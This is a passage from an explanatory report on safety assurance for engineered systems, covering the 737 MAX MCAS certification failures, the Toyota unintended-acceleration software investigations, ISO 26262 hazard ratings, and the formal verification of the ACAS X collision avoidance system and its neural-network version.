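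A separate FAA group decided what training pilots needed. In March 2016, the same month it raised the limit, Boeing proposed removing MCAS from the pilots' manual and from the list of differences between the MAX and the older 737. It argued that MCAS worked automatically in the background and that existing procedures covered any failure. The FAA agreed. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

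The panel wrote that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stays sufficiently involved, but it found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the agency. These employees also had to try to resolve problems within the company before taking them to FAA engineers. As described in the first section, Rushby defended delegation on the grounds that company engineers know their systems better than outsiders, but on the MAX this knowledge did not reliably reach the officials who needed it.

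### The disagreement over the crews

Boeing said that its assumptions followed FAA guidance and that it used them for all its aircraft. The NTSB and KNKT both confirm that the assumptions were consistent with the guidance, but this is not evidence that the accepted method was sound.

Investigators also found faults outside Boeing. The Indonesian report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). It also criticized Lion Air's maintenance and pilots, and the Florida company that supplied the sensor (Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). In 2019, the NTSB deliberately avoided the question of the pilots' performance. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed they would (AVweb, *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*).

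The dispute was sharper over the second crash. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report covered the crew's performance too little. The NTSB thought the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. The French investigation bureau also criticised the report's treatment of the crew's performance. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the sensor problem, while the NTSB thought an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor.

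The flight before the Lion Air crash shows that a crew could recover. But the design depended on nearly every crew doing so. Suppose that the sensor used by MCAS gives a false reading about 5 × 10⁻⁸ times per flight hour, as the older 737 record suggests. To keep the risk of a crash below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the crew's chance of failing must be at most

10⁻⁹ / (5 × 10⁻⁸) = 1/50.

Two of the three crews that faced the failure lost control. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would lose control, but two losses in three would be very unlikely if the true rate were 1 in 50. Boeing's assumption about pilots was therefore too optimistic to support the design, even if better flying would have saved both aircraft.

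### Changes to the aircraft and the rules

In its review of the MAX, the FAA (2021) lists the use of one angle-of-attack sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing's new software compares both sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it cannot move the stabiliser further than the pilot can counteract with the column. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020 and required pilots to train in a simulator. With these changes, the safety argument depends much less on the pilot reacting quickly and trimming completely.

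In 2019 the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. They included having manufacturers consider every alert a failure could cause, on the MAX and other airliners, and developing methods to validate assumptions about pilots. The Daily Herald reported that the FAA would review the recommendations as it evaluated changes to the MAX, and that Boeing would work with the agency.

Congress went further with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that can change an airliner's flight path without a crew command. For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate compliance findings or the review of safety assessments until it has reviewed and validated the underlying assumptions about human behaviour. This addresses the weakness on the MAX, because Boeing's employees could no longer approve such a system based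 on assumptions the FAA had not examined.

In December 2022 Congress let Boeing certify two new MAX versions under older rules on crew alerts, on the condition that Boeing give the MAX fleet an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The second change would have removed one of the main distractions on all three flights.

SAE replaced ARP4754A in 2023 with ARP4754B, which still covers the validation of assumptions. The FAA's 2024 revision of its system safety rules followed recommendations that an advisory group had made in 2001 and that the JATR panel had urged the agency to adopt. Neither document provides the missing data on how quickly airline crews respond. The panel wanted scientific studies to establish realistic response times for each kind of failure, under normal working conditions and including the effect of surprise.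 It also recommended testing cases in which pilots do not do what the designer expects, such as failing to trim. A manufacturer can run those tests without knowing how often pilots make the mistake.

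## Toyota's electronic throttle and the ISO 26262 standard for cars

Carmakers in the United States don't need a regulator's approval before selling a new model, whereas Boeing needed the FAA's approval before an airline could fly the 737 MAX. Under a 1966 law, each manufacturer certifies that its own vehicles meet the federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars, investigates defects and can order recalls, but only once the cars are on sale.

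The European Union, Japan and many other countries use type approval instead. A manufacturer may not sell a new type of vehicle until a government authority approves it, usually after a laboratory has tested samples.

Neither system requires outsiders to read much control software. The US standard for accelerator controls, number 124, requires the throttle of an ordinary car to return to idle within one second after the driver releases the pedal (three seconds in severe cold), even if one part of the system has broken or come loose. A manufacturer can test this without showing anyone its code. United Nations regulations, which many type-approval countries apply, go further for electronically controlled brakes and steering. The manufacturer must explain its safety concept, open its failure analysis for inspection and allow tests with simulated faults. But these rules don't require a line-by-line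 review of the code, and they don't cover an ordinary engine throttle.

### NASA's investigation

The throttle valve controls how much air enters the engine, and therefore how much power the engine produces. In the 2002 Camry, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the accelerator pedal and this valve with electronics. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer calculates how far to open the valve, and a motor moves it.

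Some drivers complained that their Toyotas had sped up on their own, which investigators call unintended acceleration. Toyota recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States because pedals could stick or become trapped, according to Auto Remarketing's *Fed on Toyota*. In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could also be to blame. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) examined whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could cause unintended acceleration, and whether these could realistically occur in everyday driving.

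Drivers filed about one complaint of this kind per 1.4 billion miles. Toyota reported 35 million miles of testing on complete systems between 2005 and 2010. Even if the electronics had caused every complaint, a fault that rare would have had only about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing in those tests.

NASA identified two ways the electronics might open the throttle wide without recording a fault code. Two faults in the pedal sensors could imitate a driver pressing the pedal, or the main processor's software could malfunction without the separate monitor processor detecting it.

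The engineers found a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow from tin plating, connecting the two sensor signals in the pedal of one car whose owner had complained. This was one of the two faults needed for a dangerous result in the sensor scenario. The other had to have an electrical resistance within a narrow range. Sensor faults of this kind should usually leave fault codes, but the warranty records showed too few to explain the complaints.

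### Checking the software without a model of the car

From April to August 2010, the software team examined more than 280,000 lines of code from the 2005 Camry at offices controlled by Toyota. Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, found no defect that would by itself cause unintended acceleration. But the code was hard to check. In an appendix on the software, NASA counted 9,273 variables that any part of the program could read or change. Toyota said its engineers had checked access to them by hand. The team estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks. It checked a small random sample and found no problems.

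The team also built six models of parts of the software for a model checker. It verified three of them. Two had potential problems, but only with unrealistic timing delays, and the team could not connect either to unintended acceleration.

The sixth model was inconclusive. It covered the routine that learns the pedal's released position, which can shift slightly as parts deform or when a mechanic replaces the pedal. The team tried to prove that the computer never registers a released pedal as pressed, but this was false in the model. If the released position changed too much at once, the software would stop learning and keep using the old value. In one scenario the resulting error was 5 degrees, or 13 per cent of the pedal's range.

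Whether a real pedal could shift that far depended on its mechanics and on how the car was moving. NASA had the controller's code but no simulation of the vehicle, which the first section called the plant, to connect to it. Toyota's engineers said they had developed the code without one. They had tested individual functions separately and the complete software on real hardware. Building an accurate simulation could have taken months.

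For other questions, the team simulated its own models of the software. In one set of 114,244 runs, it gave the two pedal sensors false readings lasting 20 milliseconds in total. No run ended with the throttle open more than 20 degrees and no fault detected. The runs add up to more than 250 hours of simulated operation, but each covered only 8 seconds, so they could not reveal a fault that takes a minute to develop. The cruise control tests lasted 5 seconds each.

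### One hour of data for a billion hours of driving

The throttle computer has to complete certain calculations every 4 milliseconds. If it falls too far behind, it will probably reset itself. Toyota had recorded the smallest and largest amounts of spare time over ten seconds of running. The team wanted much more data, because it estimated that Camrys with similar computers drove a combined total of about a billion hours a year.

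Toyota then recorded an hour of data at each of three engine speeds. At 6,000 revolutions per minute, after removing repeated readings, NASA had 880,571 measurements of how long a calculation waited for its turn. The team fitted a bell curve to the waits above 800 microseconds, with a mean of 983 microseconds and a standard deviation of 45. A wait of 4,000 microseconds would be 67 standard deviations above that mean. The team estimated the probability of a wait that long at around e⁻²²⁴⁵, effectively zero.

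Almost all of this confidence comes from the bell curve. None of the 880,571 measurements was a late calculation, but that alone shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the chance of one is below about 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ per cycle. A billion hours contain 9 × 10¹⁴ cycles, so this limit would allow as many as 3 billion late calculations a year. The true number is surely far lower, but the bell curve is reliable only if rare delays have the same causes as common ones. A delay caused by a software error that traps the processor in an endless loop would not follow the curve.

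The team therefore also tried to calculate the longest possible running time of each function from the code. The functions it managed to analyse needed less than 10 per cent of their available time. But the tool could not account for tasks interrupting one another, and it needed manual help with every function in the sample.

NASA concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings in the complaints. It added that modern vehicles are too complex for any reasonable amount of analysis to prove their software free of errors, so the lack of proof against Toyota's system "does not vindicate" it. US Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood left out this caution when he announced that "there is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (Auto Remarketing). Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a consultancy critical of NHTSA, complained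 that the agency had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to find out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions.

### The testimony in Bookout v. Toyota

A second group of outsiders soon read the same code. In 2007 a 2005 Camry had crashed in Oklahoma, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Koopman, a computer engineer who testified against Toyota at the October 2013 trial, writes that neither the floor mat recall nor the sticky pedal recall covered that model year (Koopman, 2014). Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal.

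The plaintiffs' other software expert was Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software. In *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr writes that lawyers suing Toyota hired him after the NASA report came out. His team had access to the code for about 18 months, compared with four months for NASA's. Barr's trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, contradict several of NASA's beliefs about the design.

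| Feature | NASA | Barr |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware that corrects memory errors in the main processor | Present | Absent |
| Second copies of critical variables | Protect the throttle control variables | Missing for the target throttle angle |
| Largest use of the stack, the memory for functions in progress | 41% | 94% |
| Monitor processor's source code | Not provided | Reviewed |

Toyota calculated the 41 per cent figure for stack use with a tool that could not handle functions that call themselves, directly or through other functions. NASA knew that the code contained such functions and that the figure excluded them. Barr found that Toyota had also omitted about 350 functions and the operating system's own use of the stack. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite other data.

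Barr's main theory was that a single changed bit in the operating system's records could stop one of the software's 24 tasks, which the court documents call Task X. This task calculated the throttle command from the pedal position. If it stopped, the task that moved the throttle motor would keep running and hold the throttle at the last command. All five of the main processor's fail-safe modes would stop too, because Toyota had put them inside Task X.

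Testers stopped the task in a car set to cruise at 68 miles per hour. The car accelerated past 90, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. The monitor processor had a check that compared brake signals, but if the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the check acted only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few drivers would do in an emergency.

These tests show what a task's death could cause, but not how often tasks die on the road. Barr conceded that he could not identify with certainty the software defect behind the crash. He attributed this partly to the design, since restarting the car erased the evidence. The theory also has a gap if Bookout had already released the accelerator when the task died, because the throttle would have stayed almost closed and the brakes should have stopped the car. In that case, the theory works only if the same memory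 corruption also opened the throttle. Barr considered this possible because the target angle had no second copy.

The jury only had to decide what was more likely than not. On 24 October 2013 it found against Toyota (Dunn, 2013, *Toyota's killer firmware*) and awarded 3 million dollars. Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. Barr's full report is confidential, so outsiders can check his slides and testimony but not the analysis behind them.

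Barr's evidence about the design is much stronger than his evidence about the crash. Anyone with the code and the processor's specifications could check whether the memory had error correction. NASA had cited error correction and the second copies as reasons why memory errors were unlikely to open the throttle. If Barr is right about those protections, NASA's conclusion about the software is weaker than it appeared in 2011, even if a pedal error caused this accident.

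### Rating a hazard under ISO 26262

In November 2011, after the crash and the NASA study, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 26262, a standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars. It addresses hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a throttle that opens without a command. The organization published a revised edition in 2018.

Engineers imagine the hazard in different driving situations and rate each combination on three scales, as if the system had no safety mechanisms of its own.

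| Rating | Severity | Exposure, as a share of driving time | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low | At least 99% of drivers can avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Below 1% | At least 90% can |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% can |
| 4 | – | Above 10% | – |

Each scale also has a zero, for cases that need no Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). The standard gives the level in a table, but adding the three ratings produces the same answer. A total of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D, the strictest. Below 7, the company's ordinary quality management is enough.

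For unintended acceleration, an engineer might choose these ratings:

| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town traffic with pedestrians nearby | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Following another car on a motorway | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Parking next to a wall | 1 | 3 | 3 | A |

The engineer then writes a safety goal, such as "prevent unintended acceleration", and gives it the highest level in the table, which here is D. That level determines how rigorously the company must design and test everything that contributes to the goal. For software, the levels resemble levels A to E in DO-178C, except that A is the strictest in DO-178C.

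### Assumptions about drivers and roads

The controllability rating is a model of the driver. If the engineer decides that at least 90 per cent of drivers could brake in time when driving in town, the total for that row falls to 9 and the safety goal drops from level D to C, even though the throttle is unchanged.

The standard's guidance suggests how to test such a rating. If 20 drivers face the fault and all of them cope, this supports a controllability of about 85 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, which the guidance accepts as appropriate evidence for a rating of 2. The number of drivers n needed to support a success rate p follows from

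pⁿ = 0.05.

To support a claim that 90 per cent of drivers can cope, a test would need 29 drivers, all of whom cope. For 99 per cent, all of 299 drivers would have to cope, so a rating of 1 usually rests on judgement.

The drivers in such a test also need to face the whole problem, because a fault can make the expected response harder, as it did on the 737 MAX. NASA found that with the throttle open 35 degrees or more, pumping the brakes removes some or all of the power assistance, because the engine no longer supplies enough vacuum. NHTSA showed that a Camry in this state could still slow down adequately from speeds up to 30 miles per hour, but the driver had to press the brake with 112 pounds of force. A driver who brakes once, hard, will probably cope much better than one who pumps the pedal. Some complaints also suggested that drivers did not know that they could shift to neutral, or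 that switching off a moving car may take a different sequence from switching off a parked one.

The exposure rating depends on a model of how people use the car. A delivery van spends more time among pedestrians than a car used mainly on motorways, and a rating for icy roads that is right in Spain may be wrong in Finland. Engineers can reach a low rating by describing the situation too narrowly. For example, town traffic may take up a third of driving time, but town traffic in rain beside a school takes up very little. The standard warns against splitting situations in a way that inappropriately lowers the level.

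The ISO 26262 rating doesn't depend on the number of cars on the road, so a throttle gets the same level whether it is installed in a thousand cars or a million. Exposure, as the rating uses the term, is also unrelated to the exposure time in an aircraft's fault tree.

### How quickly the car must react

For each safety goal, ISO 26262 sets a short time horizon called the fault-tolerant time interval. This is the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The system has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within that interval.

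Suppose that a driver can cope with an unexpected gain in speed of 1.5 metres per second. If a fully open throttle accelerates the car at 3 metres per second squared, the interval is

1.5 / 3 = 0.5 s, or 500 milliseconds.

A mechanism that takes 100 milliseconds to detect the fault and 200 to close the throttle is fast enough. In a car that accelerates twice as fast, the interval shrinks to 250 milliseconds, so the same mechanism is too slow. An engineer who reuses the throttle system needs to repeat this calculation, much as Ariane 5's engineers needed to recalculate the horizontal bias.

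According to Barr, Task X in the Camry recalculated the throttle command every 8 milliseconds, so a single wrong value would normally be replaced before the driver noticed. But the watchdog, a timer that resets the processor when the software stops responding, could let an overload continue for up to 1,500 milliseconds. In the example above, the car would gain 4.5 metres per second in that time, three times what the driver can handle. The watchdog also could not detect the death of most tasks, however long the car kept running.

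### Failure rates over a car's life

For random hardware failures, the standard uses a much longer period, the vehicle's operating life. One of its targets for a level D safety goal is an average failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour over that life. For levels B and C, the target is below 10⁻⁷ per hour. At 10⁻⁸ per hour, a fleet driven a billion hours a year, roughly NASA's estimate for the Camry, would have about ten violations of the safety goal a year, not all of which would cause accidents.

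Hidden failures make the calculated risk depend on the car's assumed lifetime. Suppose a throttle circuit and its monitor each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and the monitor fails silently. The earlier formula for an aircraft's actuator and monitor also gives the average risk here, but if nothing ever tests the monitor, the test interval is the car's whole life.

| Use of the car | Period without a test of the monitor | Average risk per hour |
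|---|---|---|
| Private car | 10,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Taxi | 40,000 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Either, with a test at every start | 30 minutes | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |

The private car meets the level D target and the taxi misses it, although they contain identical parts. An airline would have to test the monitor at a fixed interval or stop flying. Car owners usually face no such rule, and nobody withdraws a car from service when it reaches its assumed lifetime. Tests at every start are therefore much more useful in a car than additional maintenance tasks.

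A test helps only if somebody acts on the result. NASA pointed out that a failure in the throttle electronics turned on only the general "check engine" light, while a brake failure had its own red warning. Emissions rules required the fault codes behind that light, but they did not require codes for safety-critical failures. If the short circuit from the tin whisker was still present, disconnecting the battery erased the code and it did not come back, so a mechanic who did this would have left the fault in the car with no code to reveal it.

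### Components built for an unknown car

A chip maker may design a sensor or processor years before it knows which cars will use it. ISO 26262 calls such a part a safety element out of context. The chip maker assumes a safety goal and a set of conditions, designs the part to meet the goal under those conditions, and gives its customers a list of these assumptions of use.

A pedal sensor's supplier might assume that the throttle computer compares the sensor's two signals every 10 milliseconds and that the two signal circuits have separate power supplies. The company that puts the sensor into a larger system must check that these assumptions hold in that system. If one doesn't, either that company changes its design or the supplier changes the sensor and repeats the affected analysis. A separate agreement between the companies records who does which safety work.

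The Ariane 501 inquiry board had proposed something similar. The scheme still depends on the supplier noticing its own assumptions and the customer reading the list.

The Camry's monitor processor was designed before the standard, but it illustrates why assumptions of use should be written down. A Toyota manager testified that Toyota did not receive the chip's source code from its supplier or review the software's design. That can be safe if both companies know exactly what the chip checks. But Barr found that three of the chip's checks became useless after Task X died, because they had no independent information about what the driver wanted. In effect, they depended on the throttle command being right. Had someone written this down as an assumption of use, Toyota's engineers would have had a reason to ask what happens when the task that produces the command stops.

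Barr proposed another check, in which the same chip would reset the main processor if the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. He thought the chip had enough memory and all the necessary signals, so the check would add nothing to the cost of each car. Many cars already had a similar feature, called brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. After the NASA study, the U.S. Department of Transportation announced that NHTSA was considering a rule to require brake override. Such a check doesn't depend on why the throttle is open, so it works for trapped pedals as well as faulty software.

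### Hazards without a fault

A car can also accelerate dangerously when every part works as specified. Adaptive cruise control uses radar to follow the car ahead at a safe distance. On a sharp bend, that car may leave the radar's field of view. The system then detects no car ahead and speeds up to the driver's chosen speed. No component has failed and the code matches its requirements, so a search for malfunctions under ISO 26262 could miss the problem.

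ISO 21448 covers these hazards under the term "safety of the intended functionality". They include the limits of sensors and algorithms, gaps in the specification, and misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee, such as a driver who stops watching the road. The standard appeared as a preliminary specification in 2019 and in full in 2022.

The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Engineers look for triggering conditions, such as the sharp bend, and change the design or restrict where the system may operate. They also need evidence from simulation and road tests that few hazardous scenarios remain unknown. ISO 26262 mostly deals with what happens when a part of the car breaks, while ISO 21448 deals with whether the designers' set P in the safety claim included the roads, weather and behaviour that the car will meet.

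Testing cannot find every unknown scenario, so the manufacturer must decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and argue that the tests were representative. That argument is harder to check than an integrity level, but it addresses the kind of error behind Ariane 501 and the 737 MAX, where the equipment did what its specification required in conditions the specification did not cover. ISO/PAS 8800, a later document on artificial intelligence in vehicles, builds on both standards.

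### Who reviews the work

ISO 26262 requires independent review. For a level D safety goal, the person who assesses the system's safety must be independent of the department that developed it, in management, resources and authority to release the product. Many manufacturers hire outside assessors, but the standard allows the assessor to work for the same company as the developers.

Boeing employees also reviewed some of their company's work on the 737 MAX, but on behalf of the FAA, which had a legal right to see the assumptions about pilots before the aircraft entered service. NHTSA has no comparable step at which a carmaker must defend its controllability ratings, and ISO 26262 is voluntary in the United States. Koopman (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman*, told a House subcommittee considering automated vehicles that following the industry's own standards was the only viable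 way to achieve safety.

Type approval is closer to aviation certification. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires the approval authority to audit the manufacturer's safety management and test the vehicle. For most other functions, the authority's engineers examine a summary of the safety concept and a limited number of simulated faults.

In 2011, NASA recommended that NHTSA consider the controls that the aerospace, railway, military and medical industries apply to safety-critical functions. Without such controls before sale, a regulator depends on what it can learn from incidents. It could learn little from incidents involving the Camry, because NASA found no way, in the car or with diagnostic tools, to recover what the software had been doing before an unintended acceleration.

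## ACAS X: proving a collision avoidance system and its neural network version

The designers of ACAS X (Airborne Collision Avoidance System X), the FAA's newest system for preventing mid-air collisions, first wrote a probabilistic model of two aircraft and a pilot, then had a computer calculate the controller from it. NASA, by contrast, had Toyota's throttle software but no simulation of the car.

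A collision avoidance system is the last layer of protection when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep two aircraft apart. It tracks nearby aircraft and issues instructions, called advisories, such as "climb" or "do not descend". Engineers call the aircraft carrying the system the ownship and the other aircraft the intruder.

Large airliners must already carry an older system, TCAS. It extends both flight paths in straight lines, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and picks the mildest advisory that gives enough separation. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) cites simulations in which TCAS cut collision risk about 8-fold if one aircraft had it, and 62-fold if both had it and both crews obeyed. But in 2002 two aircraft with TCAS collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction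 to descend instead of the TCAS advisory to climb, and TCAS did not reverse its advice to the other crew, who were also descending.

TCAS was also hard to improve, because the effects of a small change to its rules could be difficult to predict. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010), a report for the FAA, describes some of these rules as ones "whose justification has been lost".

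### Calculating advisories backwards from a collision

*Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains the method behind ACAS X. The airliner version describes an encounter by the intruder's relative height, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the advisory already in force, and the time τ until the aircraft are close horizontally. For each possible advisory, the model gives the probability of each possible state one second later.

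The designers assign a large cost to a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. They assign small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. The computer starts at τ = 0, where every state either is a collision or isn't, and works backwards one second at a time. This technique is called dynamic programming:

C(s, τ) = min over a of [cost of a + Σ P(s′ | s, a) C(s′, τ − 1)].

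Here s is the state apart from τ, a is an advisory, and the sum runs over the states s′ that may follow. Suppose that a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. If the risk of collision is 5 per cent without an advisory and 1 per cent with one, the expected penalties are 50 and 20, so the system issues the advisory. If the risk without an advisory is 1.5 per cent, the expected penalties are 15 and 20, so the system does not issue one. The designers accept the slightly higher risk because pilots lose trust in a system that raises too many unnecessary alarms.

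An early version of this calculation took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer and produced a table of about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system looks up the current state once a second, interpolates between neighbouring entries and chooses the advisory with the lowest expected cost.

The probabilities P encode the model's assumptions that the intruder accelerates at random and the pilot responds after a random delay. In a simplified version where pilots always took five seconds to respond, the best action in the last five seconds before a potential collision was to do nothing, although a real pilot might have responded in time. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer warn that a system optimised for one fixed response can become less safe when pilots behave differently. ACAS X therefore allows for a range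 of delays, whereas Boeing assumed a single four-second response on the 737 MAX.

The time horizon is apparently 40 seconds. *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2015) reports that a version called run 13 used two tables in succession. The first has 698,819 entries, one for each combination of horizontal distance, speed and direction, and is evidently used to estimate τ. The second has 38,053,125 entries, exactly 41 times the number of combinations of the remaining variables, which is consistent with one layer for each second from 0 to 40. Reducing all horizontal motion to τ keeps the tables small but is least accurate when two aircraft approach slowly and stay close for many seconds.

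The designers tested the table with a separate encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft behave near one another that was fitted to nine months of US radar tracks. In the 2012 simulations, the risk of a near mid-air collision with ACAS X was 4.8 per cent of the risk without any system, compared with 9.0 per cent for TCAS. ACAS X also issued 40 per cent fewer alerts overall, but on approaches to parallel runways it issued 10,363, compared with 7,580 for TCAS, because the designers had left such approaches out of the model used for optimisation. Stroeve objects in *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems* that validation studies of such systems have taken only limited account of sensor errors and differences between pilots.

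### Deriving a safe region

Simulations estimate how often a system fails. The FAA also paid a team from Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to prove where ACAS X's advice is safe. The full table was too large to include in a proof, so the team worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near mid-air collision. They then compared these regions with the table's advice.

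The team used a hybrid model, which combines continuous motion with sudden changes such as a new advisory. In the model, both aircraft keep a constant horizontal speed and direction, and the intruder also keeps its vertical speed. ACAS X has exact measurements of every position and speed. The pilot responds within a set delay, normally up to 5 seconds, and then changes vertical speed at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity) or faster until the aircraft complies with the advisory.

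Consider two aircraft flying level towards each other. The advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more, which is 25 feet per second, and the pilot responds at once. At g/4, about 8 feet per second squared, the ownship reaches this climb rate after 3.1 seconds and has gained 39 feet. From then on, its height gain after t seconds is at least

25t − 39 feet.

If the aircraft are r feet apart and closing at c feet per second, they come within 500 feet horizontally after t₁ = (r − 500)/c seconds. By then the ownship must be more than 100 feet above the intruder. If the intruder starts h feet higher and t₁ is at least 3.1 seconds, the advisory is safe when

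h < 25t₁ − 139.

After t₁ the ownship is still climbing, so the vertical gap keeps growing. For an intruder at the same height, t₁ must exceed 5.6 seconds. The answer depends heavily on what the pilot does before complying:

| Pilot's behaviour before complying | Shortest safe t₁ |
|---|---|
| Responds at once | 5.6 s |
| Flies level for 3 seconds | 8.6 s |
| Accelerates downwards at g/3 for 3 seconds | 17.1 s |

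The team's 2015 comparison allowed for the pilot in the last row. That pilot must first stop a descent of 32 feet per second.

The team proved the general formulas with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. A safe region is an invariant, meaning that aircraft inside it stay inside as long as the pilot follows the advisory. ACAS X may also switch to any other advisory whose own safe region contains the aircraft. The proof therefore has no time limit. *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a method for generating such regions automatically, puts the human effort behind the proof at hundreds of hours.

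### Checking 648 billion states

Together, the two tables in run 13 define 648,591,384,375 states. The team compared the tables' advisory in every state with the safe regions. A state was a counterexample if that advisory was not provably safe but another one was.

With a three-second pilot delay, the team found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3 per cent of the total. The other 97.7 per cent included states in which no advisory was provably safe. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, count these states separately and find between 10 and 14 billion, depending on the assumptions about the pilot. They also limit the check to about 196 billion states in which no advisory was in force, and their roughly 15 billion counterexamples are nearly 8 per cent of those.

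In one counterexample, the intruder is 1,200 feet above the ownship and 4,000 feet away horizontally, closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is descending and the ownship is climbing, both at 3,000 feet per minute. If both continue, they swap heights while still far apart horizontally, and when they pass, 22 seconds from the start, they are about 1,000 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory is not to climb. The ownship levels off 155 feet above its starting height, the intruder keeps descending, and they pass 67 feet apart.

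The 2015 paper attributes this largely to poor estimates of horizontal timing, and the developers were already improving that part of the system. They had also found a similar case independently through simulation. This is good evidence that the counterexamples were relevant to the real system, though simulation could find some of them too.

### Advisories that need a later correction

The developers objected that the first analysis was too strict. When there is time, ACAS X deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it only if necessary, which made many of the counterexamples false alarms. The team then defined a second category, "safeable", for advisories that are already safe or that a later advisory can still make safe.

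Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on at the same height and will be within 500 feet horizontally in 20 seconds. "Do not climb" is not safe for all time, because a pilot can obey it by flying level into the intruder. But after five seconds, 15 seconds still remain, and an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, like the climb above, needs only 5.6 seconds if the pilot responds at once. "Do not climb" is therefore safeable. If the aircraft had started only 8 seconds apart, waiting five seconds would have left too little time.

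A safeable advisory must prevent a near mid-air collision for a limited period. At the end of that period, a stronger or opposite advisory that is safe for all time must be available. Without this second condition, the proof would accept an advisory that kept the aircraft apart for one second but left them on an unavoidable collision course. The theorem also requires every later advisory to be safeable, so it does not guarantee safety if the table fails to issue the needed correction.

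The new check found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, depending on the assumed pilot delay and acceleration. In one, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart, both descending, and closing at only 90 feet per second. The table's advisory is for the ownship to maintain its descent. A second advisory could take effect after 7 seconds, but by then neither a faster descent nor a climb is sure to avoid the intruder. An initial advisory to climb would have worked. The team turned such cases into test encounters for the developers.

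Jeannin and colleagues describe the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification of it, because they checked only the states stored there. ACAS X interpolates between those states, and the advisory it chooses may not be the best one at any of the surrounding entries. The comparison also left out the adjustments ACAS X makes near the ground and when both aircraft have a collision avoidance system. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) later relaxed one of the assumptions by treating the encounter as a game in which the intruder's pilot also makes decisions.

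### Replacing the table with neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also tell an aircraft to turn. Its tables took up several gigabytes, so researchers trained neural networks, which took up about a thousandth of the space, to reproduce their scores. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the connections until the outputs match a set of examples.

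The prototype had 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network had 300 neurons and five outputs, one for each possible advisory, and the system chose the advisory with the lowest output.

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that can prove a property of such a network for every input in a continuous range. Each neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Fixing which neurons have positive inputs makes the network linear and easy to analyse, but 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Reluplex considers a neuron's two cases separately only when necessary. It could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

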